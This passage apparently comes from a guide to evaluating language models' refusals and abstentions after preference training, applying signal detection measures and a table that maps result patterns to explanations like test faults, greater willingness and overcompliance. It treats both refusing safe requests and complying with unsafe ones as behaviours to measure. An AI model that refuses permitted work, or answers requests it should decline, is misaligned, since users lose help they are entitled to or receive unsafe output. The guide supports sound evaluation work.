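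The evaluator should calculate these figures separately for each type of pair, because safety training may reduce compliance with prohibited prompts while other training raises it on prompts with false premises. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe and safe requests. In that study, system prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused, so both models in a comparison need the same system prompt. If a model refuses every unsafe request, its z is infinite, so the paper uses a standard correction, adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

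### What each pattern suggests

An actual comparison may show several of these patterns at once, and different types of prompt may show different ones.

| Result after preference training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Blanks disappear once the template, stop tokens, length limit or filter is right | A fault in the test, not a difference between the models |
| Blanks and unexplained refusals fall, but admissions of ignorance don't | Better formatting or fewer policy refusals |
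| The model gets more right when forced to answer; d′ and the criterion stay the same | Greater competence |
| Forced accuracy stays the same; d′ rises and risk falls at equal coverage | Better discrimination, as the calibration explanation predicts |
| Forced accuracy and d′ stay the same; the criterion falls and the model moves along the same risk–coverage curve | Greater willingness |
| Forced accuracy stays the same; d′ falls and the model answers more unknown prompts | Worse discrimination, which is not proof of overcompliance |
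| Answers rise on both halves of the pairs, with d′ unchanged | Greater willingness that extends to prompts the model should decline |
| Answers rise mainly on the halves that the model should decline | Overcompliance |
| The models differ only when the prompt offers "Unknown" or a set phrase for abstaining | An effect of the prompt |
| Abstention rises steadily with the stated penalty, and the remaining answers are more often right | A threshold that the model can adjust |
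| Abstention is high or low but doesn't change with the penalty | A fixed habit, or confidence too extreme for the penalty to matter |
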